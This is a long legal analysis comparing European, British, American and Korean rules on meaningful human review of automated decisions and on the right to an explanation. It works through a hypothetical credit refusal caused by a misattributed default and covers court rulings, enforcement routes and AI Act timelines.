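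Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated in law if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. This test is more useful than one based on agreement alone, because a careful officer who confirms 92 per cent of refusals can produce the notes he made on each file.

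Employers often misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. For *Recruitment rewired*, a report published with the draft guidance, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their software only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones without all the required safeguards.

A case study in the ICO's report describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the employer assigned the manager to review them all and provided everything needed to decide differently. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment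 and personnel staff, 37 per cent of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

The employers volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is. Employers who volunteer are likely to be more confident about their practices than others. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

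The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or apply the safeguards. A token reviewer is attractive because it seems to let them avoid both. The guidance was still a draft when the consultation opened, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code of practice will follow, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

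### California's three requirements

California's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. The regulations define human involvement more tightly than Article 22 does. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

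If any of these is missing, the technology counts as substantially replacing human decision-making. A business that uses it for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care must then notify people beforehand, let them opt out, and give them information about the decision if they ask. The business can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the result. These duties apply from January 2027.

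The second requirement is the hardest for a token reviewer to meet, because someone who reads only the score and its explanation hasn't analysed anything else. But the state's privacy statute exempts data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so the statute would not cover most of the nurse's application. An employer in California who reviewed job applicants in the same way could not rely on that exemption.

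### Oversight as a duty under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. From December 2027, such a system must allow effective human oversight. Because this oversight is itself required, a company can't reduce its duties by adding a reviewer. Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do.

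| Paragraph 4 | What the overseer must be able to do | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the model accepts credit records as they arrive |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | His training covers it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | He can read the score and its explanation |
| (d) | Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | He can approve the nurse's loan |
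| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | He, or someone he can reach, can halt the refusals |

A provider could satisfy most of this list with good software and a manual. The duty is to enable the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate", and the list doesn't mention time or require anyone to catch a given share of errors. Item (b) is particularly weak, because physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them bad advice. But the article opens by requiring that people can oversee the system effectively, and states that the aim is to prevent or minimise risks. A court could reasonably read the list in light of that aim and find that an override button is not enough if nobody has time to use it.

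Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each checker would reject 60 of them. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, 40 false matches get past the first and 16 get past both. If the second checker copies the first instead of checking separately, all 40 get through.

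The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This large exemption lets legislators drop the second check where a mistake does the most harm, since a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26 places the matching duty on the deployer, here the lender, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The lender remains free to organise its own staff, and the Act does not set a caseload. "Support" is the most natural basis for requiring enough time, because training and authority are of little use to an officer who has no time to read the file.

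The lender's model would still be high-risk if a person made the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on the system's intended purpose, as shown by the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising. A model intended to assess creditworthiness still has that purpose when an officer checks its results. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as credit scoring does.

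Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its examples and marketing promote them. A deployer that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, so a lender that instructed a general language model to recommend refusals might have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

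### An official's duty to inquire

Public bodies in the United Kingdom have an older duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide, whether or not the decision is automated. The duty is named after Tameside, a case reported in 1977. The education secretary had ordered the council of Tameside, near Manchester, in 1976 to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools, and the House of Lords held that the order was unlawful.

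An official who signs an AI recommendation is still the decision-maker, so the duty is theirs. *AI in local decision making*, advice to councils from the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from, or whether they were relevant and of good quality. A council officer with a file like the nurse's would need to know that the default came from a credit agency that matches records by name.

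*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats the duty as part of the courts' review of rationality, and under that standard the authority largely decides how much to investigate. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Reading only a summary might be enough in a routine case, but it would be much harder to defend if the summary showed two different addresses or the applicant had already written to say the debt wasn't hers.

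Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two British government tools, partly under public law. One of them summarises asylum interviews. If a summary left out an applicant's account of torture, an official who relied on it would not know to check the transcript for one, even though the transcript was available.

Departments are under pressure to keep such checks short. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) expects AI to make many public-sector tasks faster and cheaper. Officials lose part of that saving if they go back to the source for every recommendation.

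### The lender's officer and his 2.4 minutes

In this example, the officer has been trained, can override the model without asking anyone, and confirms each refusal before the notice goes out. On paper, he appears to provide proper oversight. The table shows how each rule would apply to him if the lender were subject to all of them.

| Rule | In his favour | Against him | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
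| GDPR Article 22 | He acts before the notice and can override | He has no time to examine most files | Most refusals are solely automated |
| UK Article 22A | Timing, training and authority | He can't take account of the relevant data | The same, on the ICO's draft criteria |
| California | He understands the output and has authority | He analyses nothing besides the output | No human involvement, though most loan data are exempt |
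| AI Act, Article 14 | The software lets him interpret and override | The software can't give him time | The provider may well comply |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training and authority | He lacks the support to use them | The lender probably doesn't comply |
| Tameside | He reads a summary | He never checks a doubtful input | Doesn't bind a private lender; risky for a council |

These are predictions, because none of the rules sets a minimum time and the results would depend on the evidence. The results would also differ between files. If the officer spent 12 minutes on each of 600 refusals and clicked through the rest, the 600 would probably count as human decisions and the other 2,400 as automated. The lender would then be wrong to tell all 3,000 applicants that a person had decided.

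Solely automated refusals can be lawful. In the EU the lender would need one of the three exceptions, and in the UK it could usually make them if it had the safeguards in place. But a lender that relies on its officer's involvement to avoid these rules is unlikely to have set up the safeguards, so it would unknowingly be breaking the law for most of the applicants it refuses.

More time per file would improve the lender's legal position without necessarily improving its decisions. Five overconfident officers with 12 minutes per file could satisfy the British and Californian tests, because they would read the evidence and use their authority. But they would still leave 390 errors a month, compared with 300 for the model alone. Only the AI Act, which aims to minimise risks, gives a regulator an obvious reason to ask about the additional errors.

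Where the law allows automated refusals, the lender could use the officer's 120 hours better by admitting that the model decides and having him review the refusals that applicants challenge. If 300 of the 3,000 did so, he would have 24 minutes for each, and the applicants could send him evidence that isn't in their files. The nurse would challenge hers only if the notice of refusal mentioned the default.

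## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The lender has to tell the nurse more or less about its decision to refuse her, depending on which law applies. Some of the information the law requires goes instead to the lender, which has to use the model sensibly, or to an authority that checks whether the lender did.

### Information for the lender, the applicant and the authority

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions with it. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. It would be useful for the lender's instructions to state that the model accepts credit records as they arrive and cannot detect whether a default belongs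 to the applicant.

Other entries are weaker, such as the one that requires the provider to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could read this as permission to offer no explanations, although the lender must still be able to interpret the score. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explanation techniques as one way to comply. The article doesn't require anyone to pass the information on to the nurse.

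The nurse needs to know which facts the lender relied on, how much they mattered, and where to send her objection. An authority needs evidence that it can test, such as logs and validation results, because a clear letter to the nurse wouldn't show whether its contents were true. Górski notes that the Act also lets market surveillance authorities inspect source code, which would be useless to the nurse.

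### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading judgment on what an affected person can demand is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a woman identified as CK a mobile contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The agency had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and she could not work out from this how it had arrived at her score.

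That ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide what the agency had to tell her. It appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

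The agency gave CK information indicating that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been denied a 10-euro contract because of its actual assessment. The Vienna court suspected that the information was false and asked the CJEU what Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR required.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this by its purpose, which is to help people exercise their rights to state their view on such a decision and contest it. They can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons, so the court found a "genuine right to an explanation". The agency has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce her result. If the actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it has to explain how it reached the actual one.

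A company must find a simple way to tell the person which of her data it used and how, even if its system is complex. The court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation.

For example, the court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is counterfactual information, and the suggestion does not specify which of the possible changes a company should report, so the nurse's lender might mention only her income. However, the judgment also requires that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and adds that she has a separate right to see the data and check that they are correct. She would find the default by using both rights, if she thought to ask.

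A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret, or thinks it would reveal other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU found that EU law ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

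This procedure is probably the best answer to the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. An authority that has the formula and the data can test the agency's account against other people's scores, which CK can't do. But the procedure is slow, and the CJEU ruled only in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court first decided in CK's favour.

### How authorities and courts have applied the judgment

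Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably no longer be enough, and that an explanation had to address the person's own case.

In September the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a case about a man whose agent had applied for an energy contract. Within a single minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit score. The supplier had obtained the score automatically from the agency KSV1870. The supplier said it received up to 10,000 applications a month and couldn't have people assess them all.

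The authority ordered both companies to explain the decision within four weeks, and listed what the explanation had to cover:

- which specific personal data went into the score, and the mathematical and statistical principles behind it
- how important each input was and how it influenced the result
- how the score could affect whether the man got, kept or lost a contract
- all of this in a form that an average person could easily find and understand.

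This is the most practical list in any of the European decisions. The case also shows why timing matters. After the man threatened to sue over incorrect data, KSV1870 checked his score by hand and improved it. The supplier offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, almost three months after the refusal, but by then he had signed a more expensive one with a competitor.

In Germany, the SCHUFA case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled for the applicant in late 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank considered a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. The court required SCHUFA to say which data it had used, rank the data by influence on the score, and explain how changes in the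 data would alter the score. SCHUFA may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland's summary of the ruling, abstract or general information is not enough.

The required ranking could cause problems when inputs are closely correlated, because an agency might have to reverse the order after updating its model.

Courts differ on how much an agency must explain. The regional court in Bayreuth held in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) that an agency must explain how each input affects a score and with what weight, despite its trade secrets. Another Bavarian court let an agency keep the weights secret. A third court, LG München II, found in *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025) that there was no duty to explain the logic unless there had been an automated decision under Article 22.

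Austria's highest administrative court agrees with that last point. In the case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments, but it had not established that anyone had refused him anything, so the higher court overturned its ruling. People who suspect that a score has harmed them must therefore find out who used it before they can demand an explanation of it. They may not know that a shop checked their score before showing them fewer ways to pay.

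The same day, the court also decided that the general economic statistics an agency uses in its scores are not personal data, PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports. The court left open whether an agency might still have to disclose them as part of the logic.

### Three European rights compared

Two newer European laws also give people a right to an explanation. The AI Act does so in Article 86, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, and the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, does so in Article 18.

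| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Credit directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A deployer's decision based on a listed high-risk system, with such effects, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
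| Content | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic, the risks and the effect on the decision |
| Main gaps | Doesn't apply if a person was meaningfully involved | Applies only as far as no other EU law gives the same right | Covers only consumer credit, and works through national laws |

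The conditions that trigger each right matter more than the differences in what an explanation must contain. A lender can avoid the GDPR right by involving a person meaningfully in each decision, but this doesn't work with the other two. If five careful officers read every refusal, the nurse would probably lose her right under Article 15(1)(h). The credit directive would still apply because it requires only that the assessment involve automated processing, as a summary by the European Parliament confirms. The directive also lets applicants state their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

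Article 86 also applies when someone is refused a job. If a manager reads every application properly but decides on the basis of the software's output, the employer still has to explain what part the software played.

What Article 86 adds for borrowers is less clear. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides a right to an explanation. But Article 86 gives way "only to the extent" that other EU law provides the right, so a court could still apply any part of it that the directive doesn't cover. The division of work between the model and the officer might be one such part.

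Górski also finds the directive's key terms vague. The "logic" of an assessment could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Because the wording resembles the GDPR's, courts will probably turn to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to interpret it.

An older, less discussed rule may help the nurse more. If a lender refuses credit because of what it found in a credit database, it must tell the applicant, free of charge, what the search showed and which database it used. The new directive keeps this rule from its 2008 predecessor. The lender would have to disclose this even if the nurse didn't ask, and the disclosure would reveal the false default.

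### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they use a computer. The rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally must tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

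The commentary also addresses whom to compare the applicant with, a question that feature attribution raises. A lender that uses a scoring system may report the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It may also use another method that gives similar results. The choice can change which reasons the lender reports. If defaults are fairly common among all applicants but rare among those who just pass, the nurse's default will stand out more when she is compared with those who just passed.

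Regulation B requires less than the CJEU does in one respect. The lender must name the factor that counted against the applicant, but it doesn't have to explain how or why that factor did so.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes up for much of this. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors behind it. The nurse would learn almost nothing about the model from a notice that named the agency and gave "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason. But she could order the report, see a loan she never took out, and dispute it.

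The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of their algorithms. In 2023 it added that they can't tick the closest reason on the sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The circulars only interpret the rules, so lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

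### Colorado and South Korea

In its AI Act of 2024, Colorado tried to require similar notices well beyond credit, for important decisions in areas including jobs, housing, insurance and health care. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer would have had to give the principal reasons, the extent to which the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The affected person would have been able to correct the data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

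That version never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law still requires a plain-language account of an unfavourable decision and the technology's role in it. People can also correct their data and request human review.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats loan screening as a high-impact use of AI. One of its general principles is that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Companies that offer high-impact AI must plan how to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, and how to outline its training data, as far as is technically possible.

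The qualification is a serious weakness because it may let a Korean lender plead that its model is too complicated to explain, which a European lender can't do. A refused borrower in Korea may do better under the country's older law on credit information, which lets people ask how a lender's automated system assessed them, submit information in their favour, and have incorrect data corrected.

### Whether technical explanations can satisfy the law

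Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether methods such as SHAP and LIME can produce the explanations that these laws require. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined several areas of European law, including data protection, product safety, liability and the duty of company directors to check advice they receive. It found that each area requires explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully meet the requirements. The main shortcomings were in how correctly an explanation describes the model and whether it comes with an estimate of its reliability, and better methods could in principle correct both.

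Górski argues that even if these methods were perfect, their results would mean little to a consumer. The methods were developed to help engineers improve models. A lender that sends applicants a list of weights formally complies with the law but leaves them no better able to act, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". In earlier research by Górski and a colleague, lawyers who saw the output of such methods were unsure how to interpret it.

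Górski instead wants a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the result. Górski compares this with a court judgment, in which a judge is expected to give her reasons, not to describe which neurons fired while she was deciding. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply write that the expert has decided. Likewise, a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to simply cite the score.

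This would suit the nurse, because the error is in the facts of her case. But a justification can be lawful and well argued yet unrelated to how the decision was made. If the model had refused her because of her postcode, the lender could still write a plausible justification based on her income. Górski suggests that language models, backed by a set of logical rules, could write these justifications, but their reasons may not be faithful to the decision either. The CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" protects against this, and the lender can't meet it without finding out what the model did.

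Defenders of technical explanations can therefore point out that the court itself suggested one. Günther and colleagues defend the methods more cautiously, arguing that their Explanation Cards could help companies meet some of the AI Act's requirements. But a card describes only the model, so the nurse's card would present the false default as hers.

The two sides are closer than the title of Górski's paper suggests. Górski would also use technical methods to find out how the system works, then have a person turn the results into something the applicant can act on. Their more important disagreement is about what the applicant should be able to do with the explanation.

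BEUC, which represents consumer organisations from more than 30 European countries, makes the most ambitious proposal. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for official guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without being asked. A company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC also wants explanations to enable people to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, and complain to an authority.

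Automatic explanations would help the nurse a great deal, because she has no reason to ask about a default she has never heard of. She probably couldn't detect a breach of the AI Act from a letter, because the lender is unlikely to admit that its data are biased, and she couldn't check a claim that they weren't. An inspector with access to the logs is much better placed to find out. The letter only has to give her enough information to make a specific complaint.

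### Two notices for the nurse

Suppose one credit officer had 2.4 minutes for the nurse's file and confirmed the model's recommendation. The lender could send her this:

> Thank you for your application. We have considered it carefully, using modern assessment tools and the experience of our staff. Unfortunately we cannot offer you a loan at this time. Our decisions take into account factors such as income, payment history and existing commitments. We cannot provide details of our assessment because they are commercially confidential.

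Every sentence except perhaps the second is true, and it could go to all 3,000 refused applicants. The nurse would learn nothing about her own case. The lender could instead write:

> We have refused your application for a loan of 8,000 euros. A computer model estimated a 60 per cent risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications at 40 per cent or more. A credit officer read a summary of your file and confirmed the refusal, but did not check your credit record against the original loan. Two things raised the estimate. The more important was a default on your credit record, for missed payments on a loan of 4,200 euros taken out in 2022 by a borrower living in Harbour Street. The other was your income of 2,300 euros a month. Without the default, the estimate would have been 20 per cent and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if you had earned 2,900 euros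 a month, because the estimate would then have been 30 per cent. The credit agency named below supplied the record. If the loan is not yours, or anything else is wrong, you can write to us or phone. It helps to send proof, such as a document showing where you lived in 2022. An officer who was not involved in the refusal will read your whole file, can approve the loan, and will reply within 14 days. We enclose a copy of the data we used. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

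The table assumes that each rule applies to the lender. For the European rules, it also assumes that the nurse asked for an explanation and received the notice in reply.

| Rule | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fails: it doesn't connect her data with the result | Probably meets it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails: it gives neither the model's role nor the main elements of the decision | Probably meets it |
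| Credit directive, Article 18 | Fails: it doesn't explain the assessment | Probably meets it, unless national law requires more |
| US Regulation B | Fails: general factors are not specific reasons | Meets the requirement for reasons |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Fails: it doesn't name the agency | Needs the standard statements about a free report and disputes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Fails: it doesn't say which criteria decided the result | Probably meets the general principle |

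The second notice reveals the threshold but not the model's formula. There is little danger that applicants will use the threshold to manipulate their applications, as a lender might fear, when the lender checks their income against bank statements and gets the defaults from an agency.

Privacy is a harder problem, because if the default belongs to another person with the same name, the lender has told the nurse about a stranger's debt. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, disputes over other people's data go to an authority or a court, but the lender doesn't know that another person is involved. The notice therefore gives the street but not the house number, which is enough for the nurse to see that she has never lived there.

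## How the requirements are enforced

If the lender sends the nurse the uninformative notice, she can ask for a proper explanation. If the lender refuses, she can complain to an authority or sue. Authorities can also investigate without a complaint.

| Route | Who can start it | Who has to prove what | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection complaint | The affected person, or the authority itself | The lender must be able to show that it complied | An order, a ban on the processing, a fine |
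| AI Act complaint | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, or the authority itself | The authority establishes the breach from documents and tests | Repair, withdrawal, a fine |
| Claim for damages | The affected person | She proves the breach, her loss and the link between them | Compensation |
| Consumer organisation's lawsuit | An approved organisation | The organisation proves the breach | An end to the practice, sometimes compensation |
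| US state investigation | An attorney general | The attorney general, who can demand documents | A settlement or a lawsuit |

The first route is the easiest for the nurse. She only has to describe what happened, because the lender has the records and must show that it followed the GDPR. If the authority gives her no news for three months, she can take the authority to court.

An authority that receives a complaint under the AI Act has to take it into account in its inspection work, but the Act doesn't entitle the person who complained to a decision. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, questions whether such a complaint counts as a remedy.

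Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. A company that does too little faces a national ban, and authorities in other countries then have three months to object. The authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. That power could matter if the lender's paperwork were perfect but its wrong refusals mainly affected one ethnic group.

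A single borrower has little to gain by suing for damages. If the nurse borrows 8,000 euros elsewhere at 9 per cent instead of 6, she pays at most 240 euros more in the first year, which hardly justifies a lawsuit. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier to prove but withdrew it in February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It could help a patient injured by faulty software. It doesn't cover a refused loan, because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss.

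### When the AI Act's duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties, which would have started six days later.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on penalties, and the deadline for countries to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including complaints and the right to an explanation |
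| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties to make oversight possible (Article 14) and to carry it out (Article 26) are postponed until December 2027. Until then, no authority can fine the lender under either article for having an officer who signs decisions without reviewing them.

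Even then, the duties may not apply to the lender's model. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the duties began, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarifies this exemption, which depends on whether at least one unit was on the market in time. A provider could presumably keep selling the unchanged model to new lenders for years.

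Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, as Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also records. A welfare office's old system therefore has a final deadline, while a private lender's does not. The exemption also gives the lender a reason not to improve its model. If its analysts found that the model treated parental leave as unemployment, redesigning the model would help applicants but could bring it under the Act.

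The amendment weakened one duty already in force. Providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support the development of that knowledge and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### Whether people can already demand an explanation

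The postponement covers Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation of a decision based on such a system. Lawyers can therefore argue either way about whether that right exists yet.

The structure of the text favours applying Article 86 now, because the legislators postponed particular sections but not the chapter on remedies. Article 86 also refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but wrote before the amendment.

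The argument against is that being on the list isn't enough, because Article 86 requires a "high-risk AI system" and, without Article 6, nothing in force gives a system that status. On a related question, Wendehorst and Dorffner, who also wrote before the amendment, concluded that if Article 6 exempts a provider's system from the high-risk category, nobody can use Article 86 against it. By the same reasoning, the right would not apply until Article 6 does.

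Article 111 strengthens the second reading. It limits how the whole regulation applies, including the sections that weren't postponed, and it covers deployers as well as providers. Every system in use today predates December 2027. So if the lender's model already counts as high-risk, Article 111 appears to exempt it, and if it doesn't, Article 86 doesn't apply. Either way, the nurse has no right to an explanation under the Act. On this reading, she would still have none in 2028 if the lender kept the same model.

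A court could avoid that result by reading Article 111 in light of its purpose. The exemption spares companies the cost of redesigning systems they already sell or use, and explaining a decision requires no redesign. That reading would be sensible, but it departs from the wording, and only the CJEU can settle the matter. For now, the nurse should rely on the GDPR and the credit directive. The delay does more harm to job applicants whom a manager rejected after a proper review, because neither law entitles them to an explanation.

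Article 86 is also missing from the list of duties for which the Act sets a maximum fine, so each country has to provide its own penalty for breaching it. However, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, can fine breaches of any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

### Fines and settlements so far

Regulators have already enforced the GDPR against unexplained refusals. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros for failing to explain why its software had rejected a credit card application. The customer had a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why he had been rejected, the bank described its scoring in general terms and would not say what had counted against him. The commissioner found that the customer could not meaningfully contest the decision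 without knowing the reasons for it. The bank admitted the breach and changed its procedures, which lowered the fine.

Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros in a similar case in September 2025. Software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. This company, too, got a lower fine because it cooperated.

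Neither authority punished the refusals themselves. Both cases also depended on customers who knew their finances were sound and were surprised enough to ask why they were refused. The nurse might be equally surprised, but an applicant with a middling income and a stranger's default wrongly recorded on their file would probably assume the lender was right.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest paid 2.5 million dollars in a settlement with Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discriminatory effects, and that one of them put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that underwriters could override the model's decisions without adequate standards or supervision, and that the company sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.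 The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and document how it manages them. No court ruled on the allegations, but they show that a regulator can object when staff override a model's decisions carelessly, as well as when they approve them carelessly.

In the largest case of 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly 825 million euros, more than 1,600 times the Hamburg fine. Uber's size explains much of the difference, since the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

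In all of these cases the authority could identify something missing, such as an explanation, a test or a human reviewer. It could impose the fines without deciding whether a reviewer had examined the file. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court did assess whether the reviews Uber and Ola claimed were real, but in lawsuits that drivers brought.

Under the AI Act, national authorities will be able to fine a provider or deployer for breaching its duties on high-risk AI systems. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a small lender with a turnover of 40 million euros would risk at most 1.2 million euros. When setting a fine, an authority has to consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered and what the company gained or saved.

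### Why so few cases get that far

Many people never learn that software was involved in a decision about them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, treats this as a threat to the right to an effective remedy, because people can't challenge what they don't know about. One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker flagged this way may see only a manager's letter that doesn't mention the software.

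The committee wants organisations to have a duty to disclose their use of AI wherever it significantly affects people, and to explain clearly what they use it for. Under such a duty, the nurse would have learned that a model scored her, but not that her record contained a stranger's default.

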